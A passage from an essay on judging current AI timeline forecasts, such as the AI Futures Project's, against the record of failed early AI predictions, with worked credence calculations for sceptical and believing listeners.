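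Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, writes that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. He was mainly criticising people who had been too slow to expect rapid progress, not excusing failed forecasts of short timelines. His claim can't be right as a rule for setting credence, because past failures are evidence about what happens next. It works better as advice about planning. He puts the chance of an AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when 2027 passes without one.

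No poll or experiment seems to have tested whether AI predictions that missed their dates make the public discount new warnings. Roose and Jones describe such an effect and Marcus predicts one, but none of them measures it. Jones cites 89% public support for regulation, which doesn't suggest that people have stopped caring, though they may want regulation because of fraud or bias. An experiment could easily test for the effect. Half the participants would first read a list of predictions that missed their dates, and then everyone would read a current forecast and estimate the chance that it will come true.

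### What today's forecasters share with the early ones

Today's forecasters also extrapolate. In August the AI Futures Project published a simple calculation based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

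If the present speed-up is only 1.2, the gain starts at 0.2 and the same calculation gives May 2029. If the speed-up is 2 but the gain doubles every ten months, the date is early 2030. The date does not depend much on the starting point, but all these dates assume that the trend continues for years without a new insight. Armstrong and Sotala criticised the same assumption in older forecasts.

Early AI scientists mistook progress at chess for progress at everything, and their successors could be making a similar mistake with benchmarks. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader ability is uncertain. Lorica makes the same point in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), although he considers the main finding significant. Benchmarks now cover far more than chess, but choosing which experiment to run is harder to score than solving a problem with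 a known answer.

The forecasters are also still a small, closely connected group. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt for help with her article, and Kokotajlo says he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast AI's usefulness is growing. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which collected the database of 95 predictions when it was called the Singularity Institute.

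Several of these people also moved their dates because of the same METR report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shortened his forecast on the condition that "we take the METR report at face value". If five forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as only 5/4.2, or 1.2, independent forecasters. Their agreement in November 2026 is therefore not much stronger evidence than the METR report alone.

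The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but its members are advocates as well as forecasters. They want AI companies to pause or slow down, and predicting that AI will arrive soon makes the case for that more pressing. They may have come to want a pause because they expected AI soon, but a listener should still keep their advocacy in mind.

The main difference from the 1960s is that forecasters can now measure progress. *METR Time Horizons* reports METR's first estimate, that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. With recent models, it has doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown by a factor of roughly ten a year. Simon had no comparable series, so he couldn't find out within a few months that his assumptions were wrong.

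Today's forecasters also test themselves more often. The AI Futures Project aims to publish new dates every quarter. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which gives him a record on questions other than AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt described evidence that would radically shorten his forecast, and said he thought it very unlikely to be true. Describing such evidence in advance makes it harder for a forecaster to treat every development as confirmation.

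### How a sceptic and a believer would set c

A listener can estimate c, the chance that today's forecasters belong to the same population as the ones who failed, from the likely causes of the old failures. Each of the first three rows of the table covers one cause. The first number is the listener's probability that this cause explains the old failures, and the second is the chance that today's forecasters share it. Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the three products gives c.

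| | Sceptic | Believer | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overrate their own field | 40% × 90% | 25% × 60% | 30% × 70% |
| They mistook narrow progress for general progress | 40% × 80% | 25% × 20% | 30% × 50% |
| They lacked measurements and computing power | 20% × 10% | 50% × 10% | 40% × 10% |
| c | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Effective number of old failures | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that today's forecasters are sound | 22% | 44% | 38% |
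| Credence in the event | 21% | 32% | 29% |
| Discount (percentage points) | 14 | 3 | 6 |

The forecast event is that AI will be able to replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027. As in the worked example, the table uses a base rate of 10% and assumes that a listener who knows the forecaster is sound would give the event a 60% chance. The 60% is reasonable here because the team says only that the event is likely. A listener who is unsure whether the forecaster is sound would give it 35% if there were no record of failures.

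The values in the last column seem the most defensible. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, which looks like the optimism of earlier AI forecasts, but in an optimist's model the acceleration that METR later reported would not have had a probability below 4%. The 50% for narrow progress reflects how little anyone knows about whether benchmark gains carry over to messier work. These values are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the result changes.

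The failed dates explain an 11-point difference between the sceptic and the believer. Real disagreements about AI are much wider, mostly for other reasons. Suppose the sceptic also puts the base rate at 2% and thinks that only one forecaster in five is sound. His belief in the warning would be 14% before he heard about any failures and about 7% afterwards, so most of the gap between him and the believer would exist even without Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions.

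Inspecting the public evidence can also bring the sceptic and the believer closer. If both decided that the published trends alone justified a credence of 25%, the sceptic would end up at 33% and the believer at 40%. They would still disagree about the evidence that Anthropic removed.

### What a quiet 2027 would show

The November forecast puts more of the team's credibility at risk than its original scenario did. If AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, someone who gave it a 30% chance loses little credibility, because the odds that she is sound are multiplied by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. For someone who gave it a 60% chance, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. The listener in the last column would then lower the chance that the team is sound from 38% to 21%. If the AI did arrive, he would raise it to 79%.

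A near miss should count differently from a complete failure. If 2027 ended with AI doing most of the research at the leading companies under a few human supervisors, the forecast would have failed, but the team's reasoning would look good. If progress had instead fallen back to its old rate, the forecast and the reasoning would both look bad.

If companies or governments agree to slow AI down and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, we won't know whether the forecast would have been right without the slowdown. The Y2K repairs created the same problem. The team is campaigning for such a slowdown, so it would help if its members said now how large a slowdown would explain a missed date.
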